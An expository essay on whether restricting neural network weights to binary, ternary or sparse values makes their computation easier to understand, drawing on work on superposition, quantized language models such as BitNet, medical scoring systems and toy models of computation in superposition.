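# Does restricting a neural network's weights to discrete or sparse values make its computation understandable?

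## What would it mean to read a network from its weights, and which restrictions might help?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on its training data. People design this procedure, but they don't choose what the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internal parts to try to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

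One proposal for narrowing that gap is to change the network. In an ordinary network, a weight can be 0.00142, -3.7891, or almost any other number, and a large language model has billions of weights. To save memory and energy, engineers have built some networks in which each weight takes one of only two or three values, and others in which most weights are exactly zero. Such networks might be easier to read, but whether they are is an open question. The two restrictions need to be considered separately, because one limits the values a weight can take, the other limits the number of connections a neuron can have, and the evidence on them differs.

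### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the nonlinear function. With a positive weight, the incoming number raises the sum. With a negative weight, it lowers the sum, and a weight of zero is the same as no connection. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

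Neurons sit in layers. The weights between one layer and the next form a matrix, a rectangular table with one row for each receiving neuron. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream. A standard transformer layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Each part reads the stream and adds its own output back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the layer as

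h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus everything that earlier parts added. This additive structure is a large part of why researchers can study a transformer piece by piece.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a token being inside a quotation or a picture containing a dog's snout. The term is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. The paper leans towards the third, partly because it allows for features that nobody has named yet.

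A network would be easiest to read if each neuron represented one feature. Some neurons in vision models come close, such as the well-studied ones that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so we can't tell from a high activation alone which feature is present.

The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has far more that are almost at right angles, and training can give each feature its own. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. This interference is often low because most features are absent from most inputs. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still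 a hypothesis in large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behavior, such as closing a bracket. Researchers draw it as a graph, with units as nodes and the flow of information as edges. In many published circuits, the nodes are whole attention modules or MLPs, and the many weights inside each one are left unexplained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) draws circuits at the finest possible level of detail, where each node is a single neuron or channel and each edge is a single nonzero weight.

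To get around polysemantic neurons, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained on the activations of some part of a model. The SAE approximates each activation vector h as Dz, where D is a learned dictionary of directions and only a few entries of z are nonzero. D usually has several times as many directions as h has coordinates. A person or a program then inspects the inputs that make an entry of z large and proposes a meaning for it. Many entries are far more specific than single neurons. But researchers are then interpreting the model through a second learned model, and Gao and colleagues object that circuits found this way may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the original model's own mechanism.

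That objection is one reason to want to read the weights directly. Another is that activations are evidence only about the inputs someone tried, whereas the weights are the same for every input. But a weight has no meaning apart from the two units it joins, and if both units are polysemantic, the weight serves many purposes at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes this problem for single weights, where zeros are trivial to interpret but a nonzero weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

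### Three things that "understandable" can mean

Claims that a network is understandable mix up at least three achievements, and a network can have any one of them without the others.

A network is checkable if a computer can answer exact questions about its behavior, such as whether any input within a given range changes the output, or whether two networks agree on every possible input. A program may prove the answer to such a question, but the proof may not help a person understand how the network arrives at its outputs.

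A network is readable if a person can say what its parts stand for, how they combine, and what the network will do on an input not yet tried. Readability depends on the reader as well as the network. It falls as the number of parts grows, and falls sharply when the parts have no names.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the network actually computes. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) notes that for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a proposed circuit is genuine or only looks plausible. The usual test is ablation, which means removing units or weights, by setting them to zero or to their average, to see what changes. A circuit is sufficient if the behavior survives when everything outside the circuit is removed, and necessary if the behavior fails when only the circuit is removed.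 A circuit can pass both tests even when the explanation of what its parts mean is wrong.

A printout of every weight in a model is perfectly faithful but impossible to follow, while a simple explanation of one neuron can be easy to follow but wrong. The later sections therefore specify which of the three each study's results bear on.

### The hope, and where it comes from

The idea that simple weights make a model readable is older than language models. It started with scoring systems, which doctors have long used to predict a risk by adding up a few points. The CHADS₂ score for stroke gives one point each for recent heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack. In the terms used above, such a score is a single neuron whose weights are small whole numbers. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive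 Scoring Systems*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) held that scoring systems need integer coefficients to be interpretable, and proposed a method for learning them from data.

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, developed the method, SLIM, and applied it in a hospital. SLIM looks for the list of coefficients λ that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + C₀ · (number of nonzero coefficients) + ε · (sum of their absolute sizes)

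while allowing only whole numbers in a fixed range, for instance -10 to 10. The constant C₀ is the most accuracy that the method will give up in order to drop one item from the score. The constant ε is so small that it only breaks ties, so that the method prefers coefficients of 1 and 1 to the equivalent 2 and 2. Both restrictions are present in this recipe: the coefficients take few values, and few of them are nonzero.

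The aim was to screen for obstructive sleep apnea using the hospital's data on 1,922 patients, with 33 yes-or-no facts about each. The doctors asked for at most five items, a false alarm rate of at most 20%, and plus or minus signs that agreed with medical knowledge. SLIM's score adds 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and 2 more for an index of at least 40, and subtracts 6 for being female. It predicts apnea if the total exceeds 1. In cross-validation it caught 61.4% of the cases, with a false alarm rate of 20.9%. Ridge regression, a standard linear method, caught 66.0%, or 4.6 percentage points more, at about the same false alarm rate, but it used 30 unrestricted coefficients.

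This score illustrates all three senses of "understandable". It is checkable, since its five items distinguish only 24 kinds of patient, and anyone can list them all. It is readable, since a doctor can calculate it at the bedside. Ustun and Rudin's medical collaborators also put it into words. For a man, predict apnea if he is 60 or older, has hypertension, or has an index of at least 30. For a woman, predict it only if her index is at least 40 and she is also 60 or older or has hypertension. This verbal rule is not quite faithful, since it disagrees with the score on 2 of the 24 kinds of patient. For example, a woman of 65 with hypertension and an index of 25 scores 4 + 4 - 6 = 2, so the score predicts apnea but the verbal rule does not. Summaries of networks with millions of weights therefore need testing, since even a verbal summary of five whole numbers can be wrong.

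The SLIM score seems to owe its readability more to having few entries than to using whole numbers. On the same data the Lasso, a method that favors short lists but allows any coefficients, gave 0.13 for snoring, plus 0.12 for hypertension, minus 0.26 for being female, minus a constant of 0.17. It was a poor screening tool that caught only 29.3% of cases, though with fewer false alarms. But it is almost as easy to read as the SLIM score, since a person can work it out with a pocket calculator. A list of thirty-three whole numbers would be tedious to follow. Ustun and Rudin credit both the short list and the whole numbers, and they cite the old finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. That finding supports keeping the list short but has no bearing on whether its entries should be whole numbers.

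A deep network is harder to read than a scoring system, more because its intermediate units have no known meaning than because of its size. Each item in a scoring system has a known meaning before anyone learns the coefficients, but in a deep network only the inputs and outputs do. A neuron in the tenth layer adds up other neurons, and a reader who sees weights of +1, +1 and -1 on three of them learns very little until someone works out what those three neurons represent. Restricting the weights of a deep network will therefore help only if it also makes the intermediate units easier to interpret.

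Limiting a network to few connections might make it easier to understand. Gao and colleagues reason that if each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, training is less able to spread one concept across many of them. The argument for limiting weights to a few values is weaker. An unrestricted network has many equivalent versions because, as Elhage and colleagues observe of word embeddings, applying a linear transformation and later its inverse scrambles every coordinate but leaves the output unchanged. Restricting weights to +1 and -1 rules out most of these transformations, since they would turn the weights into arbitrary decimals. This fixes which coordinates the network uses but doesn't make any of them stand for one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) tested experimentally whether restricting weights to a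 few values makes a network easier to understand.

### The formats

Engineers developed these formats to save resources. According to *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), a standard weight takes 32 bits of storage, and the usual smaller formats take 16, 8 or 4. Storing weights at low precision is called quantization, and binary and ternary weights are its extreme cases.

For binary weights, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *BitNet*, subtract the average of the weight matrix W from every entry and keep only the sign:

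W_binary = sign(W - mean W), with scale β = mean |W|

An entry above the average becomes +1 and any other entry becomes -1. A single scale β then multiplies the whole matrix to keep its overall size close to the original's.

For ternary weights, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, divide by the average magnitude, round to the nearest whole number and clip whatever falls outside the range from -1 to 1:

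W_ternary = clip(round(W / γ), -1, 1), with γ = mean |W|

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to γ to avoid division by zero.) The rule sets every weight whose magnitude is less than half the average to zero. A weight with three equally likely values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, which is why these models are called "1.58-bit". They are also commonly called "1-bit", which is imprecise.

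Rounding to n bits keeps more levels. With Q = 2ⁿ⁻¹ - 1 and m the largest magnitude in the group of numbers,

W_n-bit = (m / Q) · clip(round(Q · W / m), -Q - 1, Q)

At 8 bits Q is 127, and in that form *BitNet Distillation* (2025) applies the rule to activations. The same arithmetic works for weights.

Magnitude pruning removes connections by setting the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. The remaining weights can still take any value.

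A row of four weights, (0.9, -0.1, 0.4, -1.2), shows the differences. The weights average 0, and their average magnitude is 0.65. The last column gives the weighted sum a neuron with this row would compute if all four inputs were 1.

| Format | The row becomes | With its scale restored | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, -0.1, 0.4, -1.2) | the same | 0 |
| 4-bit | (5, -1, 2, -7) | (0.86, -0.17, 0.34, -1.20) | -0.17 |
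| Ternary | (1, 0, 1, -1) | (0.65, 0, 0.65, -0.65) | 0.65 |
| Binary | (1, -1, 1, -1) | (0.65, -0.65, 0.65, -0.65) | 0 |
| Half pruned | (0.9, 0, 0, -1.2) | the same | -0.3 |

The binary row treats the negligible -0.1 and the dominant -1.2 as equals. The ternary row drops the -0.1 but can no longer tell 0.4 from 0.9. The pruned row is the shortest, with two terms, and it keeps their relative sizes. (The binary sum matches the original here by luck; other inputs would separate them.)

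A binary or ternary model restricts its weights to two or three values, but the numbers those weights act on can take many more. In the models of Ma and colleagues (2024), the embeddings stay at full precision, and the activations that pass between layers take 8 bits, which allows 256 levels.

### Training under a restriction, and rounding afterwards

An engineer can restrict a network's weights after training, by rounding or pruning them, or during training, so that the network learns to work within the restriction. The two methods raise different questions for someone trying to read the network.

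Ordinary training uses a derivative to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. With discrete weights, this gives no signal, because a tiny change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight, which Wang and colleagues call the latent weight. The network processes inputs with the rounded weights, but the program computes corrections as if there were no rounding and applies them to the latent weights. After training, the program discards the latent weights, and the network runs on the rounded ones alone.

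Suppose a latent weight is 0.30 in a ternary matrix whose average magnitude is 0.65. The ratio is 0.46, which rounds to 0, so the network uses 0. Corrections may move the latent weight to 0.31 and then 0.32 without changing the network. At 0.33 the ratio passes one half, and the weight in use jumps from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues noticed that small corrections often had no effect for this reason, and found that larger training steps were the simplest fix.

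Sparse training doesn't need the trick. Gao and colleagues start with a fully dense network. At each step they make an ordinary correction, then set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer entries as training proceeds. They still compute corrections for the zeroed entries, so a connection that has been cut can return.

At one bit per weight, training a model with binary weights from the start works far better than rounding its weights after training. Wang and colleagues compared language models with 6.7 billion weights by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (a perplexity of 15 is like guessing among 15 equally likely tokens). The 16-bit model scored 15.19, and a model trained with binary weights from the start scored 17.07. When they rounded the 16-bit model to one bit after training, the better of two methods scored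 about 3 × 10²¹. Guessing uniformly over their vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens would score about 16,000, so the rounded model was far worse than blind guessing.

Rounding the weights after training works well at milder settings, such as 4 bits per weight. In the same comparison, a 4-bit version scores 16.05. *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which averages 64.9% accuracy on five common-sense reasoning tasks at 16 bits. With a good rounding method, it averages 64.5% at 4 bits and 62.8% at 3 bits. At 2 bits, simple rounding methods give 54.5% or lower, and retraining the rounded model raises accuracy to about 60%.

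A network rounded lightly after training computes nearly the same function as the original, so it probably keeps the original's mechanisms, including any mixing of features in its neurons. A network trained under the restriction may have learned entirely different mechanisms. An interpretability result about one kind of network may therefore not hold for the other.

### How much is left to read

A neuron in a small language model might have 2,000 inputs. To follow its computation, a reader has to account for every nonzero term in its sum. The table shows how many of these terms each format leaves for such a neuron, and roughly how many bits it takes to write down its weights.

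| Format | Connections left | Bits for the row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16-bit | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Binary | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ternary, 42.19% zeros | about 1,156 | about 3,160 |
| One weight in 1,000 nonzero, 16-bit | about 2 | about 53 |

Binary weights keep every connection and split the 2,000 inputs into two groups. The neuron adds the total of one group and subtracts the total of the other. That description is short, but each group may have around a thousand members, and it doesn't explain why any of them is there. Ternary weights add a third group, which the neuron ignores. By the bit counts, the ternary row takes more storage than the binary one, but it has fewer terms to explain, so a more compact row isn't necessarily easier to read.

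The ternary figure uses a measurement from BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a language model with about 2 billion weights. Ma, Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on 4 trillion tokens (*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, 2025). Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey counted the zeros in that model and 28 other ternary language models, with storage savings in mind (*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, 2026). Zeros made up between 29.66% and 51.48% of the weights, depending on the model. At these model-wide averages, the neuron with 2,000 inputs would keep between about 970 and 1,410 connections.

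The measurements give no evidence that ternary models become truly sparse as they grow. In the TriLM family, the share of zeros falls from 41.0% in the smallest model, with 99 million weights, to 38.7% in the largest, with 3.9 billion. In the ParetoQ family, it rises from 41.1% to 47.1% between 125 million and 1.5 billion. Bonsai 27B, one of the larger models in the set, has the lowest share of all.

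The ternary rule explains much of this, because it zeroes any weight whose magnitude is below half the average. It would zero about 31% of the weights if they were normally distributed before rounding, and about 39% if they followed the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. Most of the measured fractions of zeros are close to these values or somewhat higher. The match is only rough, since the 29 models come from several recipes, but it suggests that the zeros are largely a by-product of rounding. The rule does not reward using fewer inputs per neuron. Getting down to two connections takes a deliberate limit on the number of nonzero weights, as in the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained.

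The two restrictions also differ in their effects on performance and efficiency. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has discrete weights, averaged 54.2 on a broad set of benchmarks and needed 0.4 gigabytes of memory. Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of the full-precision models of similar size that Ma and colleagues (2025) tested, averaged 55.2 and needed 2.6 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and as unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. However, those models have only two connections per neuron to explain, compared with more than a thousand in BitNet.

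## Can a network with discrete or sparse weights still mix several concepts in one neuron?

A neuron with two connections is easy to describe, but it is easy to understand only if it represents one feature. Neither discrete nor sparse weights guarantee this. Two neurons can represent four features even when all their weights are +1 or -1, or when half their weights are zero. How much a network mixes its features depends mainly on how many features it has per neuron and how often they occur together, but also on its random starting weights.

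### Why sharing pays when features are rare

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the task involves four features. The network can give two of the features a neuron each and ignore the others, or it can make all four share the neurons. Ignoring a feature causes errors whenever that feature is present, while sharing causes errors only when certain features are present together. If each feature is independently present in 1 in 100 inputs, a given pair appears together in only 1 in 10,000.

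Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in small trained networks. Each network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Its outputs went through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The format of the weights was the same in all these runs, and only the data changed.

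### Four features in two neurons

The opposite pairs need no fine-grained weights. Take four features x₁ to x₄, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), and two neurons with the binary weights (1, 1, -1, -1) and (1, -1, 1, -1):

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ - x₃ - x₄

h₂ = x₁ - x₂ + x₃ - x₄

For simplicity, these neurons pass on their sums unchanged, so they can hold negative values, as the coordinates of a residual stream can. We can read the features back by using the same weights in reverse. The scores for features 1 to 4 are, in order, h₁ + h₂, h₁ - h₂, -h₁ + h₂, and -h₁ - h₂. We then subtract 1 from each score and apply ReLU.

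| Features present | (h₁, h₂) | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, -2) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, -1) | (0, 2, -2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 2, -2, -2) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, -2) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The network exactly recovers any single feature, as well as four of the six possible pairs. The other two pairs are lost because feature 1 cancels feature 4 and feature 2 cancels feature 3. Any three active features include one of these cancelling pairs, so the network recovers only the remaining feature.

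If each feature is present with probability p, this layer makes a mistake with probability 2p² - p⁴. At p = 1%, that is one input in 5,000. Two neurons that each represent one feature and ignore the other two make a mistake with probability 2p - p², or about one input in 50. Sharing neurons between features therefore reduces the error rate about a hundredfold at p = 1%, but less than twofold at p = 50%, where the error rates are 44% with sharing and 75% without.

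A reader can see the exact value of every weight in this network, and the weights are as simple as possible. But h₁ = 1 could mean feature 1 or feature 2, and the reader can't tell which from the first neuron alone.

The ternary weights (1, -1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, -1) recover the same features with half the connections. They give h₁ = x₁ - x₂ and h₂ = x₃ - x₄. The scores are h₁, -h₁, h₂ and -h₂, and ReLU alone recovers any single feature. Features 1 and 2 cancel, as do features 3 and 4, so the chance of a mistake is the same as before. This version also preserves strength. A feature present at 0.3 comes back as 0.3, whereas the binary version would lose it when subtracting 1. The two layouts are geometrically the same except for scale and a 45-degree rotation.

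The zeros help a reader a little, since each neuron now serves two features instead of four. They can't help further without dropping a feature. If m features each use c of the n neurons, the average neuron serves mc/n features. Even if zeros reduce c to 1, the average is m/n, which is above 1 whenever there are more features than neurons.

Larger layers have far more room for concepts to share neurons. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of +1 and -1. Two patterns chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√n, on a scale where identical patterns overlap by 1. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 0.03. Binary weights therefore provide plenty of directions that are almost at right angles, which is enough for superposition. The small overlaps also create spurious links between unrelated features in the weights, which some alternatives to restricting weights try to separate out.

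### Computing many things with few neurons

The neurons in these examples only store features, but real layers also combine them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how few neurons are needed to do this. Their task is to compute the logical AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features when only a few features are present at once. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 1) is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has one clear meaning, but 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

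Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron counts the features present in its subset and subtracts 1, so it stays at zero unless at least two are present. The average output of all the neurons connected to both feature 1 and feature 4 shows whether those two features are both present. Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If only features 1 and 4 are present, all 20 output 1, so the average is 1. If only features 1 and 7 are present, a neuron among the 20 outputs 1 only if it is also connected to feature 7. If one of them is, the average is 0.05, which is close enough to zero.

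The weights in this construction are both two-valued and sparse, yet each neuron takes part in a great many ANDs. Each input weight is 1 with probability log²m/√d, where d is the number of neurons, and 0 otherwise. Every bias is -1. The weights that read out a given pair are either 0 or the reciprocal of the number of neurons being averaged. For an error of at most ε, the proof uses d proportional to log⁸m/ε², so the share of nonzero input weights is about ε/log²m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows.

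However, the theorem is about very large m. With natural logarithms and the proof's unstated constants set to 1, keeping the error to 0.1 on 1,000 features would take about 500 million neurons, a thousand times more than the obvious design. The construction would start to save neurons only at a few hundred thousand features.

The weights can also be this simple only when each input has its own coordinate. Inside a deep network, the inputs may already be in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle that case by multiplying the matrix of zeros and ones by a second matrix that unpacks the features, but the product is generally neither two-valued nor sparse. They also prove that a suitable readout can recover all the ANDs from a wide enough layer with random, dense, real-valued weights. Simple weights are therefore sufficient but not necessary for this kind of sharing. The random-weight result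 also means that a researcher may be able to read a concept off a network's activations even if the network never uses that concept.

Training doesn't necessarily find the sparse construction. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a network trained on the same task differed from it in key ways. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later paper on the problem, describes the circuits as dense.

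### What fewer bits per weight can and cannot prevent

Low precision limits how much a network can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive the limit by counting. A network whose weights take up B bits has at most 2ᴮ settings, so it can perform at most 2ᴮ different tasks. For example, m features can be arranged in m! orders, so a network that rearranges them into a given order needs at least log₂(m!) bits for almost all orders, and this number grows like m log m. Computing m′ chosen ANDs likewise takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. The argument makes no assumption about the network's architecture, and a version of it holds even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs.

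For 1,000 features, log₂(1000!) is about 8,530 bits. If a single square matrix holds all the weights, n neurons provide n² weights, and the minimum number of neurons follows directly:

| Format | Bits per weight | Fewest neurons | Features per neuron at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 24 | about 42 |
| Ternary | 1.585 | 74 | about 14 |
| Binary | 1 | 93 | about 11 |

These figures are lower bounds, and a working network may need many more neurons. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 1 raises the bound about fourfold, to 93 neurons. The bound would have to reach 1,000 neurons to rule out superposition.

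Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their bound, computing m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. The weights need only a constant number of bits each on average, so coarse weights allow neurons to be shared almost as densely as possible. The construction handles only yes-or-no features, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of features present at once.

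The bounds imply that enough quantization or pruning will make a network lose some of what it computes. If an engineer cut the bits per weight in a network already near the limit, the network would have to drop features or use more neurons. Dropping features without adding neurons could reduce how much the remaining features share neurons, but the model would no longer compute the dropped ones.

Measuring a sparse network in bits means counting the positions of its nonzero weights as well as their values. A network with 1,000 neurons, each with one connection, can rearrange 1,000 features without any neuron sharing features. Recording which input each neuron reads takes about 10 bits, or about 10,000 bits in total, which is not far above the minimum of 8,530 needed to specify the rearrangement. For this task, superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons but saves very little information.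 A wide, sparse network could do the same work and be much easier to interpret.

### Does training lead to this kind of computation?

The proofs show what suitable weights can do, but not whether training produces such weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) had trained a toy network that seemed to provide evidence that it does, because the network appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. When few inputs were active, its average squared error per feature was below 0.0833, which is the error of a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50.

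In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The original network embedded its inputs in random directions that overlapped slightly, and a residual connection carried the overlaps to the output. This was equivalent to training the 50 neurons on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes a little of every other input into each output. When the researchers removed M, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. Making M larger reduced the error, up to a point. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the network went straight back to the simple solution.

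Given the critique, this toy network is no longer evidence that training produces computation in superposition. The critique doesn't affect the proofs, or the experiments in which Elhage and colleagues found networks storing more features than they had dimensions. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network. A substitute they built by hand from M alone performed better than the simple solution but worse than the trained network.

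Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) restored some of the evidence in a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. (Heimersheim had also worked on the critique.) They removed the mixing and minimized the average fourth power of the error instead of the usual average square. The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. Their network then learned all 100 features about equally well, whereas it had learned only half of them with squared error. The best baseline without superposition had about 26 times the error of the network trained with the fourth power.

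This network's weights could take any value during training, but the input weights settled into two groups, one close to -0.02 and the other around 0.34. Each feature had large weights to 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron had large weights from 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced all the input weights with two values, and the output weights with a scaled inverse computed from them, the error rose by only about 13%. The network had come close to a sparse, two-valued format without being constrained to it, but its neurons were still polysemantic.

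The regular weights did make the network easier to understand. Apart from the pattern of large weights, three numbers describe almost everything it does. To check that the pattern identifies the feature, the researchers placed the activations produced by one feature on the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was the second feature. But each feature was represented by the set of neurons that responded, not by any one of them. The researchers also knew all 100 features in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

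Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, found much the same in a toy network that had to report which few tokens from a large vocabulary were present. The input weights again fell into two groups, so each token had its own small set of neurons. The network reported a token as present if all the neurons in its set were active, so it occasionally reported an absent token when the tokens that were present together activated that token's whole set. Gibson's explanation of the network is incomplete, and the post gives no evidence that large language models work this way.

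### Sharing without a shortage of neurons

In all these cases the network had more features than neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism.

Training starts from random weights, so each feature has a stronger weight to one neuron than to the others. In this toy network, training also penalizes activations. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, while the benefit of representing the feature makes weights grow in proportion to their size. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink, until each feature is represented by a single neuron. With m neurons, the probability that two given features start with their strongest weights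 to the same neuron is 1/m. If those two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them stops being represented by that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and the neuron continues to represent both features.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the clashes have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula well. To make sharing unlikely, the network would need roughly n² neurons, or about 65,000 for 256 features.

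Every weight in these trained networks ended up at 0 or close to 1 or -1. A neuron shared by two features had one weight near 1, one near -1 and zeros elsewhere, like a row of the ternary example. Some neurons still had two meanings even though the weights were sparse and nearly discrete and the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The setup favors neuron sharing because the training data contained only one feature at a time, so opposite features never cancelled each other out and sharing did not hurt performance. A commenter on the preliminary report predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, although noise in the neurons can have a similar effect, according to the published paper.

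Nobody knows how much of the mixing in large models is incidental. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a neuron's responses to several features don't reveal the source of the mixing. Showing that a layer holds more features than neurons requires recovering that many features from it. The distinction matters when fixing the problem, because adding neurons is an inefficient way to remove incidental mixing. As a more efficient fix, the preliminary report proposes duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

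### More neurons with fewer connections each

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested splitting neurons without increasing the number of nonzero weights. Their main example is a logical formula with 32 on-or-off inputs, grouped into 8 clauses of 4. The formula is true if all four inputs in at least one clause are on. It is true for half of the test cases, so guessing scores 50%.

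They first trained an ordinary network with 8 hidden neurons, each of which read all 32 inputs. Then they replaced each neuron with two that each read half of the inputs and kept a copy of the original output weight. They pruned the smallest weights to return to the original number of weights. They split the inputs either randomly or in a way that kept the four inputs of each clause together. They then gave all the networks the same further training.

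| Network | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Random split | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

In the original network, some clauses had a clear pattern of weights and others were blurred together. After the split by clause, all eight patterns were clear.

Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, meaning cases where one neuron reads every input of two different clauses. In a network with r neurons that read everything, each neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses. After a split by a factor of α there are αr neurons, and each reads a random 1/α of the inputs. With k inputs per clause, a neuron collides on a given pair only if it reads all 2k inputs, which has a probability of about (1/α)²ᵏ. The number of collisions therefore changes by a factor of about

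α · (1/α)²ᵏ = 1/α²ᵏ⁻¹

For α = 2 and k = 4, the factor is 1/2⁷, or 1/128. The original network has 8 neurons and 28 pairs of clauses, which makes 224 collisions, and the estimate reduces them to fewer than 2. (The approximation assumes many inputs. An exact count for 32 inputs gives a factor of about 1/409.)

Collisions can't be the whole explanation, though. After the split by clause, each of the 16 neurons receives four whole clauses and so has 6 collisions, for a total of 96. The random split leaves far fewer collisions but was much less accurate, probably because removing connections at random also breaks clauses apart. At this size, there is about a 43% chance that no neuron receives all four inputs of a given clause. The paper's condition for covering every clause with 95% probability would require about 41 original neurons, and this network had 8.

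A direct measure of overlap supports this reading. It gives a feature a score of 1 if its weights don't overlap with any other feature's, and 1/2 in both two-neuron examples above. For formulas with 8 clauses, the scores totaled 3.9 in the original networks, 7.0 after a split by clause and 6.8 after a random split. The two splits separated the features about equally well, so the gap in accuracy must come from something else.

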